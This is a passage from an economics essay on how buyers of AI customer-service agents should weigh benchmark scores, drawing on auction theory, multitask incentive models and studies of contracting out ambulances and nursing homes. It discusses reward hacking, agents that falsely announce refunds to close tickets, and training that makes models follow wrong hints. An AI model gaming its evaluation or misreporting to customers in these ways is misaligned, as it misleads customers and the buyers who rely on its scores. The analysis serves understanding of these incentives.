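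A gap in the middle gives suppliers a new reason to underbid. If both suppliers have costs of $50,000, both should bid $100,000, and each has an even chance of a $50,000 profit, worth $25,000 on average. If one bid $34,000 instead, it would win for certain and, under the usual rule, be paid its rival's bid of $100,000, for a profit of $50,000. Zhang's rule cuts that payment to $67,300. Underbidding then earns only $17,300, which is less than the $25,000 average from bidding $100,000.

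### From a floor price to a score cap

A benchmark could create a similar problem if the highest-scoring agents gain some of their points through bad conduct. A score cap would then work like the floor price. With a cap at 90%, an agent that resolves 97% of test tickets would get the same credit as one that resolves 90%, just as a bid of 60 has no advantage over a bid of 70 when the floor is 70.

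The theorems about floor prices don't establish this, because they concern bids in money, and in the basic model the buyer has no other information about the suppliers. The analogy needs three premises of its own, and a critic can challenge each one.

Adverse selection can occur only if suppliers differ in conduct. They may not differ much, because developers use similar training methods and several bidders may resell the same model. If all the agents on offer behave alike, the retailer can't infer anything about conduct from a high score and has no reason to discount it. The models tested on τ-bench did differ in how often they broke the rules, but that difference may not hold in another job.

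Adverse selection also requires worse conduct to yield a higher score for the same price. The analogy is weakest here, because a builder who uses poor materials almost always saves money, whereas careful training may raise an agent's score and its honesty together. High-scoring agents must behave worse on average than others at the same price; it is not enough that some agents gain points by cheating.

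Finally, a cap is at most a remedy for conduct that the buyer still can't see after reasonable checks. The retailer can award points directly for conduct that shows up in its transcripts. Lopomo and colleagues make a similar point about their own auction, where the buyer would do better with a scoring rule if it could write quality into the contract.

Even if all three premises hold, a score cap works differently from a floor price. In the lowball lottery auction, suppliers that bid the floor price tie, and the winner is drawn at random. Agents above a score cap still compete on price, so if low prices also go with poor conduct, the retailer would still favor badly behaved agents. It could add a floor price, or compare the conduct of agents tied on score more closely.

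The retailer also has less need to treat high scores equally if suppliers cannot lower them. Suppose it preferred an agent that scored 90% to one that scored 97%. If the scores came from the retailer's own trial, the second supplier could submit a version that fails some tickets on purpose, and the agent's conduct would be no better. The retailer could then do no better than treat the two alike, as in a price auction. But a supplier can't lower a score that is already public, and it probably wouldn't build a weaker agent for one small customer.

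A different theory does recommend score ceilings. *Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design* (Andreyanov, Krasikov and Suzdaltsev, 2024) studies suppliers that must invest in quality before they bid and cannot recover the money if they lose. With two suppliers, the buyer's best procedure is sometimes to ignore bids above a certain score and favour one supplier, which pays to be favoured. This limits how much the suppliers wastefully duplicate each other's investment. The buyer in this theory can see quality and make payment depend on it, so the result does not support score ceilings as a defence against hidden misconduct.

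### The weight for a small buyer

A small buyer can decide how much weight to give benchmark scores without designing an auction. Its purchase is too small to affect how developers train their agents, so it can treat the agents on the market as fixed and only has to estimate what a higher score predicts about an agent's worth.

Let s be an agent's benchmark score, h its conduct and p its price. The buyer gains w₁ from each point of score, holding conduct fixed, and w₂ from each unit of conduct. The agent is then worth

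w₁s + w₂h − p

The buyer sees s and p but not h, so it has to use its best prediction of h. Suppose that among agents at the same price, expected conduct changes by β for each extra point of score, and that price itself reveals nothing more about conduct. Expected conduct is then α + βs, where α is a constant. Putting this in place of h gives an expected worth of

w₂α + (w₁ + w₂β)s − p

The first term is the same for every agent, so it cannot affect the choice. The weight on the score should therefore be **w₁ + w₂β**, where w₁ is the value of the work that the score measures and w₂β is the value of the information it provides about conduct.

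Suppose the retailer handles 100,000 tickets a year. Resolving one more percentage point of tickets saves staff from handling 1,000 of them, at $2 each, so w₁ is $2,000. If a unit of conduct is one fewer false statement per 1,000 tickets, each unit prevents 100 false statements a year. At $5 each, as in the refund example, w₂ is $500.

| What comes with each extra point of score | β | Weight per point |
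|---|---|---|
| 1 fewer false statement per 1,000 tickets | +1 | $2,500 |
| No change | 0 | $2,000 |
| 2 more false statements | −2 | $1,000 |
| 4 more false statements | −4 | $0 |
| 5 more false statements | −5 | −$500 |

Suppose one agent scores ten points higher than another and costs $15,000 more a year. If β is zero, the extra points are worth $20,000 and the retailer should buy the higher-scoring agent. If β is −2, they are worth only $10,000 and it should buy the cheaper one.

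The retailer can set the weight without knowing why score and conduct are related. Training for the benchmark may cause false statements, or developers who care about scores may happen to neglect honesty. The weight is the same in both cases, as long as the agents on offer resemble those the retailer used to estimate β. The reason does matter if many buyers adopt the same weight, because suppliers may then respond to it.

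Lowering the weight requires evidence, or at least a considered belief, that higher-scoring agents behave worse on average; general distrust of benchmarks is not enough. The formula is linear in β, so a retailer that cares only about the average result should use its average estimate of β. If it thinks β is equally likely to be −2 or +2, that average is zero, and it should leave the weight at $2,000.

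Price may also indicate how an agent behaves. Suppose that, among agents with the same score, each extra $1,000 in price comes with 0.5 fewer false statements per 1,000 tickets. That improvement is worth $250, so the retailer should count only $750 of each extra $1,000 against the more expensive agent. If the improvement were worth the full $1,000, the retailer would have no reason to prefer the lower price. A floor price has a similar effect on low bids.

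The formula adjusts for the average pattern and can't identify exceptions. In the refund example, supplier C's agent scored higher than B's and also made far fewer false statements, but no weight on the score would show that C's agent is unusually honest for its score. If the retailer tests conduct directly, it should estimate β again among agents with the same test result. If the test were perfect, the score would add no information about conduct, so the retailer should value the score at its full $2,000 and each unit of conduct separately at $500.

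### When to lower the weight and when to cap the score

A lower weight is right when score and conduct are related in about the same way across the whole range. If β is −2 throughout, each point is worth $1,000, whether it takes an agent from 80 to 81 or from 96 to 97. With a cap at 90, the retailer would treat agents scoring 90 and 97 as equal, although it should expect the second to be worth $7,000 more.

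A cap is right when the relationship between score and conduct changes at the top of the range. Suppose each extra point comes with one more false statement per 1,000 tickets up to a score of 90, and with four more per point above 90. The retailer would then credit $1,500 for each of the first 90 points and nothing for the rest. A single average weight would give too little credit for differences below 90 and too much for those above. If the change occurred in the middle of the range instead, the retailer would want a flat stretch there, where extra points earn no more credit, like the gaps in Zhang's auction.

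Suppose instead that each point above 90 comes with five more false statements, and so lowers the agent's expected worth by $500. If the scores are public and fixed, a small buyer should deduct $500 a point. If suppliers can lower their scores at will, a deduction achieves nothing and the retailer has to settle for a cap. The best cap would be slightly below 90. With a cap at exactly 90, agents with much higher scores would get the same credit as an agent scoring 90, which is more than they are worth on average. As with the floor price, the retailer should move the cap until the credit matches the average worth of the agents that reach it.

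A cap can also make sense for reasons unrelated to conduct. The retailer might already have staff on duty who can handle the last 10% of tickets at no extra cost, so that w₁ falls to zero above a score of 90. If conduct also doesn't vary with the score above that point, further points are worth nothing.

If w₁ stays at $2,000, the retailer that sets a cap is assuming that each point above it adds about four false statements per 1,000 tickets, enough to cancel the value of the extra work. That is a strong assumption, and the retailer may have only two or three agents above 90 to judge it from. If their records don't clearly show such a sharp change, a lower weight across the whole range is easier to justify.

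## Effort diversion: when weight on the benchmark draws work away from conduct

A small buyer can treat the agents on the market as fixed. But if many buyers reward the same benchmark, developers will train their next agents to do well on it. Supplier C's developer, for example, might train its agent to hand fewer customers to staff. Whether the next version also tells more falsehoods depends on how work to raise the score affects conduct. Economists first studied this question for workers whose pay depends on only part of their job.

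### Why weak rewards can beat strong ones

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered workers with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a bonus may lead teachers to neglect those. Critics of the proposal preferred a fixed salary, and Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out when the critics would be right.

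In their model, a worker receives a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. The worker adds effort to a task until the extra bonus is no longer worth the extra effort. Two tasks are **substitutes** if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, for instance because both take up the same hours. They are **complements** if effort on one makes the other easier. A teacher who has drilled grammar, for example, may find it easier to teach essay writing.

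If the employer can measure only one of the two tasks, the best bonus for it is lower when the tasks are substitutes and higher when they are complements. With substitutes, a smaller bonus on the measured task is the only way pay can encourage work on the other.

In one extreme case, the best bonus is zero. Suppose a builder will work 40 hours a week for a fixed fee and divide them between taking care and keeping to the schedule as the homeowner asks. She can measure whether he finishes on time but not how much care he takes, and without any care the job is worthless. With the fixed fee, she can ask him to spend 25 hours on care and 15 on the schedule. If she adds even a small bonus for finishing on time, he spends all 40 on the schedule. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the fixed fee is best in this case even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

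A buyer of AI agents still has reasons to consider benchmark scores. An agent with mediocre conduct has some value, and training that raises the score need not take an equal amount away from conduct. A benchmark score also helps the buyer choose a capable agent, whereas the homeowner's bonus only has to motivate a builder she has already chosen.

### A model of how benchmarks steer developers

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapted this theory to AI benchmarks. A benchmark designer announces how much each test item counts, and a developer then decides how to improve its model. The scores are

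y = Aa + ε

and the other symbols are as follows:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y | The model's score on each item |
| a | The developer's effort on each activity, such as initial training or later fine-tuning |
| A | How much each activity raises each score |
| ε, Σ | Random noise in the scores, and its variances and covariances |
| C | The cost of effort, which is ½aᵀCa and so rises with the square of effort |
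| v | The weight of each item in the published score |
| w | The value to society of one more unit of each item |
| r | The developer's aversion to risk |

The developer's payoff is the weighted score, vᵀy, less the cost of effort and an allowance for risk. The developer maximizes this payoff by choosing effort C⁻¹Aᵀv, which gives expected scores of Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ. Haupt and colleagues call M improvability. The entry Mⱼₖ is how much the expected score on item j changes when the weight on item k goes up by one.

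The designer wants the greatest value after subtracting the costs of effort and risk:

wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − ½r·vᵀΣv

The best weights are therefore

**v\* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw**

If the scores had no noise, each item's best weight would equal its value. Noise lowers the best weights because the developer's effort may go unrewarded. For a single item with w = 1, M = 1 and rΣ = 0.25, the best weight is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.80.

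Haupt and colleagues also audited the items in OLMES, a collection of multiple-choice benchmarks. They valued each item using a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they would like AI to take over or help with. They estimated improvability by comparing versions of a 4-billion-parameter model that had received different amounts of training, and noise by comparing eight training runs of a smaller model that differed only in their random starting point. Fine-tuning on worked examples was the cheapest way to improve about half of the items, so a benchmark that counts all items equally may steer developers toward those items.

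The audit estimated value, improvability and noise separately for each item. It did not estimate the matrices A, C, M and Σ, calculate v\*, or estimate how work on one item affects another. The items test knowledge and reasoning instead of conduct. Haupt and colleagues also excluded items on which performance fell as training increased, though such items might have been a sign of diversion. A buyer therefore can't learn from the audit whether work on a benchmark harms honesty.

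### When conduct carries no weight

The formula for v\* lets every valuable quality carry weight. Buyers who award contracts on the benchmark alone give conduct a weight of zero. Haupt and colleagues do not work out this case, but it follows from their model. Let 1 stand for the benchmark score and 2 for conduct, and let σ be the variance of the noise in the score. With v₂ = 0, the designer's objective becomes

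(w₁M₁₁ + w₂M₁₂)v₁ − ½(M₁₁ + rσ)v₁²

which is greatest when

**v₁ = (w₁M₁₁ + w₂M₁₂) / (M₁₁ + rσ)**

M₁₁ is how much extra weight on the benchmark raises the score, and M₁₂ is how much the same weight raises or lowers conduct. Buyers should give the benchmark less weight than they would if conduct did not matter when M₁₂ is negative, and more when it is positive. The formula matches Holmstrom and Milgrom's for the teacher's bonus, where M₁₂ is negative if the tasks are substitutes and positive if they are complements. In the benchmark model, M₁₂ also depends on whether single activities affect both qualities.

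Suppose C's developer can reward the agent in training for every ticket that stays closed, or train it to check the payment system and the refund policy before it replies. A unit of effort on closing tickets raises the score by 0.8. A unit on checking raises the score by 0.6 and conduct by 0.4. Each activity costs half the square of the effort spent on it, so M₁₁ is 0.8² + 0.6², or 1. M₁₂ is the sum, over both activities, of the effect on the score times the effect on conduct. If a unit of effort on closing lowers conduct by 0.8, M₁₂ is 0.8 × (−0.8) + 0.6 × 0.4, or −0.4.

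The table below shows results for different effects of closing on conduct, with w₁ = w₂ = 1 and rσ = 0.25. Net value is the value left after subtracting the costs of effort and risk.

| Effect of closing on conduct | M₁₂ | Best weight v₁ | Change in score | Change in conduct | Net value | Net value if v₁ = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.48 | +0.48 | −0.19 | 0.144 | 0.080 |
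| −0.3 | 0 | 0.80 | +0.80 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| +0.2 | +0.4 | 1.12 | +1.12 | +0.45 | 0.784 | 0.720 |

A buyer who ignores conduct would set the weight at 0.80. That is too high in the first row and too low in the last, and the resulting loss is 0.064 in both. Unfounded distrust of a benchmark can therefore cause as large a loss as unfounded trust. In the middle row, closing tickets harms conduct, but the benefit from checking cancels the harm, so evidence that one way of raising the score makes agents less honest is not enough to show that M₁₂ is negative.

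The best weight on the benchmark reaches zero when M₁₂ is −1. If a unit of conduct were worth five times as much as a unit of score, the best weight would reach zero at −0.2. Buyers who care a lot about honesty therefore have to worry about even a little diversion.

They would do even better if they also scored conduct. If they could measure it in the first row with noise equal to the benchmark's but independent of it, the full formula would give a weight of 0.69 to the benchmark and 0.64 to conduct. The developer would then almost stop rewarding closed tickets, cutting that effort from 0.38 to 0.03, and would raise its effort on checking from 0.29 to 0.67. The gain in score would fall from 0.48 to 0.43, but conduct would improve by 0.24 instead of worsening by 0.19, and the net value would rise from 0.144 to 0.334. The benchmark can have more weight than before because conduct is now weighted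 too.

If the benchmark had no noise, v₁ would equal w₁ + w₂(M₁₂/M₁₁). A small buyer's weight has the same form, with β in place of M₁₂/M₁₁. But β describes the agents already on sale, while M₁₂/M₁₁ describes how a developer responds to incentives, and the two can have opposite signs. Well-funded developers may do better on both score and conduct, which makes β positive, yet each might neglect honesty if buyers put more weight on the score. In that case, a large buyer that relied on β alone would set the weight too high.

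### When tools multiply faster than tests

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make a more general claim: any agent trained under an incomplete evaluation will neglect the qualities that the evaluation leaves out. They treat the agent itself as dividing up its effort, in the sense that its behaviour fits that description. The result rests on four assumptions:

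1. The quality of the agent's work has several dimensions.
2. The evaluation covers only some of them.
3. The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a fixed budget of effort, such as computing power.

The model also assumes that each unit of effort improves only one quality. It describes the agent's behaviour as a mixture, in which a share λ follows the evaluation and the rest follows what the buyer values. Each quality then has a distortion index, D, which compares the agent's effective weight on that quality with its true value:

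- For a scored quality, D = λ × (reward ÷ value) + (1 − λ).
- For an unscored quality, D = 1 − λ.

If λ is 0.5 and the evaluation rewards fast replies at 1.4 times their value, the index is 1.2 for speed and 0.5 for unscored honesty. Wang and Huang suggest calculating the index before deploying an agent. A developer might be able to do this for its own reward model, but a buyer usually can't see the rewards used in training.

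The index ranks qualities by how much they gain or lose. With a fixed budget, only relative weights matter, so a scored quality with an index below 1 can still get too much effort, contrary to Wang and Huang's claim that it gets too little. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable and the output of each grows with the square root of effort. If one has an index of 0.9 and the other 0.5, the first gets 76% of the effort, although its ideal share is half.

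Wang and Huang's fifth assumption is that every tool adds at least one quality to check, and so does every pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, an agent with T tools has at least T + T(T − 1)/2 such qualities, which is 55 for 10 tools and 5,050 for 100. A tester who can run three checks per tool covers 55% of them with 10 tools and 6% with 100. Wang and Huang proved that coverage falls toward zero unless evaluation resources grow at least as fast as the square of the number of tools.

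The proof counts every quality equally, but a retailer cares much more about how its agent combines the refund tool with the payment system than how it combines the calendar with the currency converter. A tester who starts with the important pairs can cover most of what matters to the retailer with a small share of the checks.

Wang and Huang also conclude that the harm grows as coverage falls, but their proof does not establish this. Suppose output again grows with the square root of effort, all qualities are equally valuable and λ is 0.5. If the reward for each scored quality equals its value, the loss from distortion falls from 4.8% of the attainable value with 10 tools to 2.4% with 100. With 100 tools, so few qualities have a score that the agent spreads its effort almost evenly.

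The loss rises from 9% to 55% if the few scored qualities together carry a reward equal to the value of the whole job. Procurement is closer to this case, because the whole contract may depend on whatever the buyer scores.

### Does work on the score come at the expense of conduct?

In Wang and Huang's model, more effort on the score leaves less for everything else. That is realistic within a single conversation if the agent has limited computing power. It is also roughly right for one training run, where the developer's staff and hardware are fixed. Over several years, however, a developer that wins more contracts can afford to spend more on both its scores and its conduct. Haupt and colleagues' model allows for this by letting effort grow at a rising cost.

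The assumption that effort never serves two qualities at once is harder to defend. Training C's agent to check the payment system raises both its score and its honesty. Wang and Huang concede that such overlap weakens their result, but argue that unscored qualities would still get less effort than they should. Even if they are right, weight on the benchmark doesn't necessarily make conduct worse. In the last row of the table above, rewarding the score improves conduct.

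Experiments on calibration offer some evidence about M₁₂. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure, which is one kind of honesty. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They rewarded only correctness in one version and both correctness and calibration in another. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

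| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other sets of questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

When training rewarded only correct answers, calibration improved on the kind of question used in training but got worse on other kinds. A buyer who tested only familiar questions would have concluded that M₁₂ was positive. Adding a reward for calibration lowered accuracy on the familiar questions by less than one percentage point, so this experiment showed little of the trade-off that a fixed budget of effort would produce.

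Accuracy and calibration did conflict in other experiments. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for correct answers to mathematics problems, and its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to over 0.98. They proved that if a model is overconfident but tends to be more confident when it is right, the directions of training that improve accuracy and calibration partly oppose each other. Training that discourages confident answers then also discourages many correct ones. The quantity they calculated has the same form as M₁₂ and is negative.

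Ma and colleagues then gave separate rewards to two parts of each reply, rewarding the reasoning for a correct answer and the stated confidence for calibration. The model became as accurate as one trained for accuracy alone, and its calibration error fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommended a similar separation for people, with easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A conflict between score and conduct may therefore come from the training method, in which case developers could remove it if buyers gave them a reason to.

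The loss in accuracy also depends on the questions. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares reward schemes that make models more or less cautious. Under more cautious schemes, accuracy held steady on some data sets and fell on others. It may have fallen because cautious models declined to answer more often. The retailer's trial is similarly biased against honest handovers.

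The same reward can even produce opposite conduct in different training sets. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, rewarded a very small model for correct answers to multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Most versions of the training included a user's hint, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time. The reward never depended on whether the model followed the hint. Soubki and colleagues then tested how far wrong hints changed the model's answers:

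| Hints correct in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

They explain the result with an equation from evolutionary biology. For conduct that can be read from the replies themselves, the change in its average level in one training step is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

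Here s measures the conduct in a reply, and ω is the reply's probability after the training step divided by its probability before. Suppose 20% of an agent's replies falsely announce a refund, and a training step makes those replies 10% more likely, raising their share to 22%. This can happen even if the reward takes no account of false announcements, as long as such replies tend to come with higher rewards.

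M₁₂ therefore depends on the tasks in the benchmark and on the training method, and at 50% or more correct hints it differed even between runs of the same training. If false announcements usually count as resolved tickets, training on such tickets will tend to produce more false announcements. If the benchmark checks the payment record and gives credit for an honest handover, the same amount of training could make the agent more honest. These experiments used small models and simple questions, so they can't establish M₁₂ for a commercial agent. A buyer without better evidence should not assume that M₁₂ is negative.

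### One buyer among many

A single retailer will hardly change how a large developer trains its models. Suppose M₁₂ is −0.4 and buyers give the benchmark a weight of 0.80 when awarding contracts. If a retailer that accounts for 1% of the developer's sales cuts its own weight to 0.48, the average weight falls to 0.797 and conduct improves by about 0.001. If every buyer made the same cut, conduct would improve by 0.13.

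The retailer also shares any improvement with all the other buyers. A buyer with 1% of the market has 1% of the influence on training and gets 1% of the benefit, so its return is 0.01% of what the whole market could gain. Thirty such buyers acting together would have 30% of the market and a return of 9%. Each would get 0.3%, which is 30 times what it could get alone.

A small buyer can therefore keep to the weight based on β. How developers respond matters to a national government, a cloud company that chooses a default model for its customers, and buyers who agree on a common scoring rule. Such a rule could spread through standard tender documents, like those the World Bank requires its borrowers to use. If thousands of buyers rely on one index, its designers can also change developers' incentives by adding a conduct test.

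Competition between developers may make it harder to ease the pressure. Haupt and colleagues extended their model to two developers that compete for a prize, since the top-ranked model attracts a disproportionate share of customers and follow-on contracts. In this version, doubling or halving every weight makes no difference, because the same developer still wins. The pressure depends on the size of the prize and the relative weights. Buyers who rank agents on a single benchmark would therefore achieve nothing by lowering its weight. They would have to base the award partly on something else, such as price or a conduct test.

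*Performance Manipulation* (2026) describes a similar problem in machine-learning contests. Contestants put too much effort into routine work, which AI has made easy and which inflates the measured result, and too little into the creative work that the organizers want.

Even a small buyer can influence work that a supplier does only for that buyer, such as writing the agent's standing instructions or fine-tuning the model on the retailer's old conversations. If the retailer pays only for resolved tickets, the supplier would have a reason to instruct the agent to avoid handing customers to staff, and adding that instruction would take a few minutes.

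## Contractors who cut what the contract leaves out

If the contract doesn't say when an AI agent should hand customers to staff, instructing the agent to avoid doing so doesn't breach the contract. Human contractors have similar freedom once they have signed. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should pay a contractor to run a prison, school or hospital and when it should use its own employees. Their answer depends largely on how much harm the contractor can do by saving money in ways the contract allows.

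### Cost cuts and improvements

In the model, whoever runs the service can look for ways to cut its cost or improve its quality. Cost cuts usually do some harm, as when a prison hires cheaper guards. The contract can't list every such change in advance, so neither the cuts nor the improvements breach it. Both sides can see the results but can't prove them in court.

Effort e on cost cuts saves S(e) and does harm worth D(e). Effort i on improvements adds G(i), after deducting what the improvements cost. With effort also counted in dollars, the total gain is

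S(e) − D(e) + G(i) − e − i

A contractor controls the prison, so it can cut costs without asking and keep the whole saving. It earns more from an improvement only if the government agrees to a higher price, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally. An employee needs permission for both kinds of change, so when she proposes a cost cut, she bargains over the saving minus the harm. If the government can carry out part of her idea without her, she bargains over only the remaining share, λ.

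In this table, S′, D′ and G′ are the extra saving, harm and improvement from one more dollar of effort.

| | Cuts costs until | Improves quality until |
|---|---|---|
| Best for both sides together | S′ − D′ = 1 | G′ = 1 |
| Contractor | S′ = 1 | ½G′ = 1 |
| Employee | ½λ(S′ − D′) = 1 | ½λG′ = 1 |

The contractor cuts too much because it ignores the harm, and it improves too little because it gets only half the gain. The employee cuts and improves too little. A contractor is therefore always cheaper, but its quality may be higher or lower than the employee's. Unlike Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, this one doesn't require that more of one kind of effort leave less time for the other. The contractor also cuts too much when the government expects the harm and insists on a lower price from the start, because the lower price gives it no reason to stop.

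Suppose either a contractor or an employee could run the retailer's refund desk, and that effort e on cost cuts saves 2√(20,000e) dollars a year. The employee's ideas are useless without her, so λ is 1 and she works as hard on improvements as the contractor would. The two then differ only in their cost cuts. The net gain below is the saving minus the harm and the effort.

| Harm per dollar saved | Contractor's saving | Net gain | Employee's saving | Net gain |
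|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $40,000 | $16,000 | $18,000 | $12,150 |
| $0.50 | $40,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $3,750 |
| $0.80 | $40,000 | −$12,000 | $4,000 | $600 |

The contractor is the better choice if each dollar saved causes less than 33 cents of harm. If λ were ½ and improvements offered as much potential gain as cost cuts, the threshold would rise to about 63 cents, because the employee would have less reason to improve anything.

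### When contracting out still wins

Hart and colleagues found that a contractor is clearly better when cost cuts do little harm. Their example is garbage collection, where cheaper staff and poorly maintained trucks hardly affect the result. A contractor is also better when there is little to cut and in-house employees have weak incentives, because the contractor will do more to improve the service. In-house provision is clearly better only if the harm nearly cancels the savings and the contractor has no important advantage in making improvements.

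A buyer can sometimes reduce the harm by writing more quality requirements into the contract. Governments buy weapons from private firms partly because they can specify how a weapon must perform. Competition also helps if customers can judge quality and change providers. A contractor that lowers quality then loses money, and in the ideal case it has exactly the right incentives.

Hart and colleagues lean against contracting out prisons, especially maximum-security ones. American accreditation standards mostly required written procedures, not results, and barely covered the quality of guards. The operator of an immigration detention centre in New Jersey kept to the contract's terms on what types of worker to hire, but hired people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. In Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries in fifteen months, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons.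 The state's evaluators gave this little weight because the prisons may have reported injuries differently. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic evidence on quality.

### Stockholm's ambulances

Ambulance services in Stockholm County offer a much better test. The county let private firms compete for five-year contracts in some areas and reserved others, in central and western Stockholm, for its own ambulance company. It could fine a firm if an ambulance lacked a specialist nurse or if a crew was slow to set off, with a limit of 90 seconds for emergencies. It also monitored how quickly crews reached patients, but no fine depended on how patients fared. In 2012, an hour of service cost €93.90 from the private firms and €116.70 from the public company.

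In *The Quality and Efficiency Between Public and Private Firms*, Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022) studied more than a million ambulance assignments from 2009 to 2016. Patients couldn't choose their ambulance, and dispatchers usually sent the nearest available one, whoever owned it. But private crews mostly served the suburbs and outlying towns, where patients were younger and healthier, so a simple comparison of death rates would have favoured them.

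Knutsson and Tyrefors therefore compared patients who called from the same block, an area of roughly 190 by 140 metres, and whose calls had the same priority. Within a block, the type of crew depended on which ambulance happened to be free and nearby. They also checked 36 patient characteristics, such as age and earlier illnesses. Only two differed significantly between patients with private and public crews, about as many as would be expected by chance.

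| Outcome | Private crews compared with public crews |
|---|---|
| Time to set off | 8 seconds shorter |
| Time to reach the patient | 61 seconds shorter |
| Patients left at home | 3.2 percentage points more |
| Patients admitted to hospital within a day | 1.2 points fewer |
| Deaths within a day | 0.1 points more |
| Deaths within three years | 0.42 points more |

About 31% of all patients died within three years, so an extra 0.42 percentage points is an increase of 1.4%. Knutsson and Tyrefors put the number of patients served by private crews at about 100,000 a year. At that number, about 420 of each year's patients died within three years but would have lived longer than that if the county had sent a public crew. The study's sample contains closer to 80,000 private assignments a year, which would give about 340. Even on the study's lowest valuation, the lost years of life were worth €10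 million a year, while contracting out saved at most €6.2 million.

The study measures the effect of sending a crew from one of these private firms instead of the public company, under these contracts. There were only three private firms at first and two after 2011, so the result may partly reflect how those firms were run. The study also can't show whether competition improved the public company, because any improvement would have helped the public company's patients, who are the comparison group.

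The extra deaths occurred mainly among patients whom crews left at home. Public crews left about 10% of their patients there, and private crews about 13%. Judging from hospital admissions, about a third of the additional patients left at home were ill enough to have been admitted. Private crews also recorded vague diagnoses more often and heart and circulatory conditions less often, but they identified cardiac arrest, which is hard to miss, as often as public crews did.

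The share of patients who died within a year rose by 0.26 percentage points. If the 3.2-point rise in patients left at home caused all of that increase, being left at home would have raised each extra patient's risk of dying within a year by about 8 points. That is a large effect, but Knutsson and Tyrefors found it consistent with medical studies of timely treatment for heart disease and stroke.

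The firms received a fixed sum, so they earned nothing extra by leaving a patient at home. Knutsson and Tyrefors instead attribute the difference to staffing. Staff turnover was about two thirds higher at the private firms than at the public company, and the private firms relied more on overtime. One avoided the legal limit on overtime by employing people through a subsidiary. Private employees earned about 10% more a year but worked at least 17% more hours, so their hourly pay was lower. The private firms' specialist nurses also had lower school grades, although some of the differences in measured ability were imprecisely estimated. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on deaths, because patients were assigned to crews by chance, but the firms' treatment of their staff was not random.

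### The opposite result in nursing homes

Contracting out appears to have had the opposite effect in Swedish nursing homes. In *Privatization and Quality* (2014), Bergman, Johansson and colleagues studied 276 municipalities from 1990 to 2009, 85 of which opened their homes to private bidders in that period. Few people under 70 live in nursing homes, so the researchers measured how death rates among older people changed relative to those of people aged 60 to 69 in the same municipality. They then compared this relative change in municipalities that had opened their homes to bidders and those that had not.

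Death rates among people aged 70 and over fell by 1.7%, as did the cost per resident. Bergman and colleagues estimate that residents, who typically lived for about two years after entering a home, gained about four weeks of life. The contracts did not mention death rates, so the municipalities got an improvement in quality that they had not contracted for.

The evidence that private provision caused the change is weaker here than in Stockholm. Municipalities chose whether and when to invite bids, and those that did may have changed other services for older people at the same time. Comparison with people in their sixties can't remove the effect of such changes.

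The two studies also measured different things. Bergman and colleagues used death rates for whole municipalities, so their estimate includes any improvement that competition caused in homes that stayed public. The ambulance study compared private and public crews working side by side. Both results could be true of a single service, since private homes might be worse than public ones while both were better than before the municipality invited bids.

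### What could explain the clash

Knutsson and Tyrefors suggest that the results may differ because ambulance patients cannot choose their provider. User choice is unlikely to explain much of the improvement in nursing homes, because only seven municipalities had introduced it by 2009, four of them in the early 2000s, and the municipality normally decided who got a place in a home.

Reputation is a more plausible explanation. Before a stricter procurement law in 2008, Swedish municipalities had considerable freedom to choose the winning bidder. Nursing-home contracts lasted almost four years on average, and the municipality could usually extend them. The market was also growing, so a firm with a bad reputation could lose a lot of future business. Bergman and colleagues offer this as one possible reason for their result and question whether it would last under the new law. They also suggest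 that competition may have improved management.

The kind of work may also explain the difference. An ambulance crew decides in a single visit whether a stranger needs a hospital, and rarely learns whether it was right. Nursing home staff see the same residents every day, and relatives can visit and complain. Neither study tested this explanation.

Evidence from British hospitals suggests that the effect of competition depends on how prices are set. Bergman and colleagues describe a study by Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) of a 1990s reform that made hospitals compete while negotiating their prices. Waiting times, which officials measured, got shorter, but quality that nobody measured or published got worse. Later studies of hospitals with fixed prices mostly found that competition improved care. For other services, such as job placement and vocational rehabilitation, Knutsson and Tyrefors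 cite experiments in which contracting out made little or no difference.

Stockholm's contracts may also have been at fault. The county made major changes to its requirements in the 2017 tender. In *Ansökan om forskningsmedel*, a grant application to the Swedish Competition Authority, Tyrefors (2024) proposed to repeat the ambulance study with data from 2017 to 2023. The project examines whether better contracts can solve the problem or whether some services are unsuitable for private providers, according to *Procure Better*, its description at Stockholm's Research Institute of Industrial Economics (IFN). It is due to finish in July 2027, and whether the stricter contracts closed the gap is not yet known.

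### From ambulance crews to AI agents

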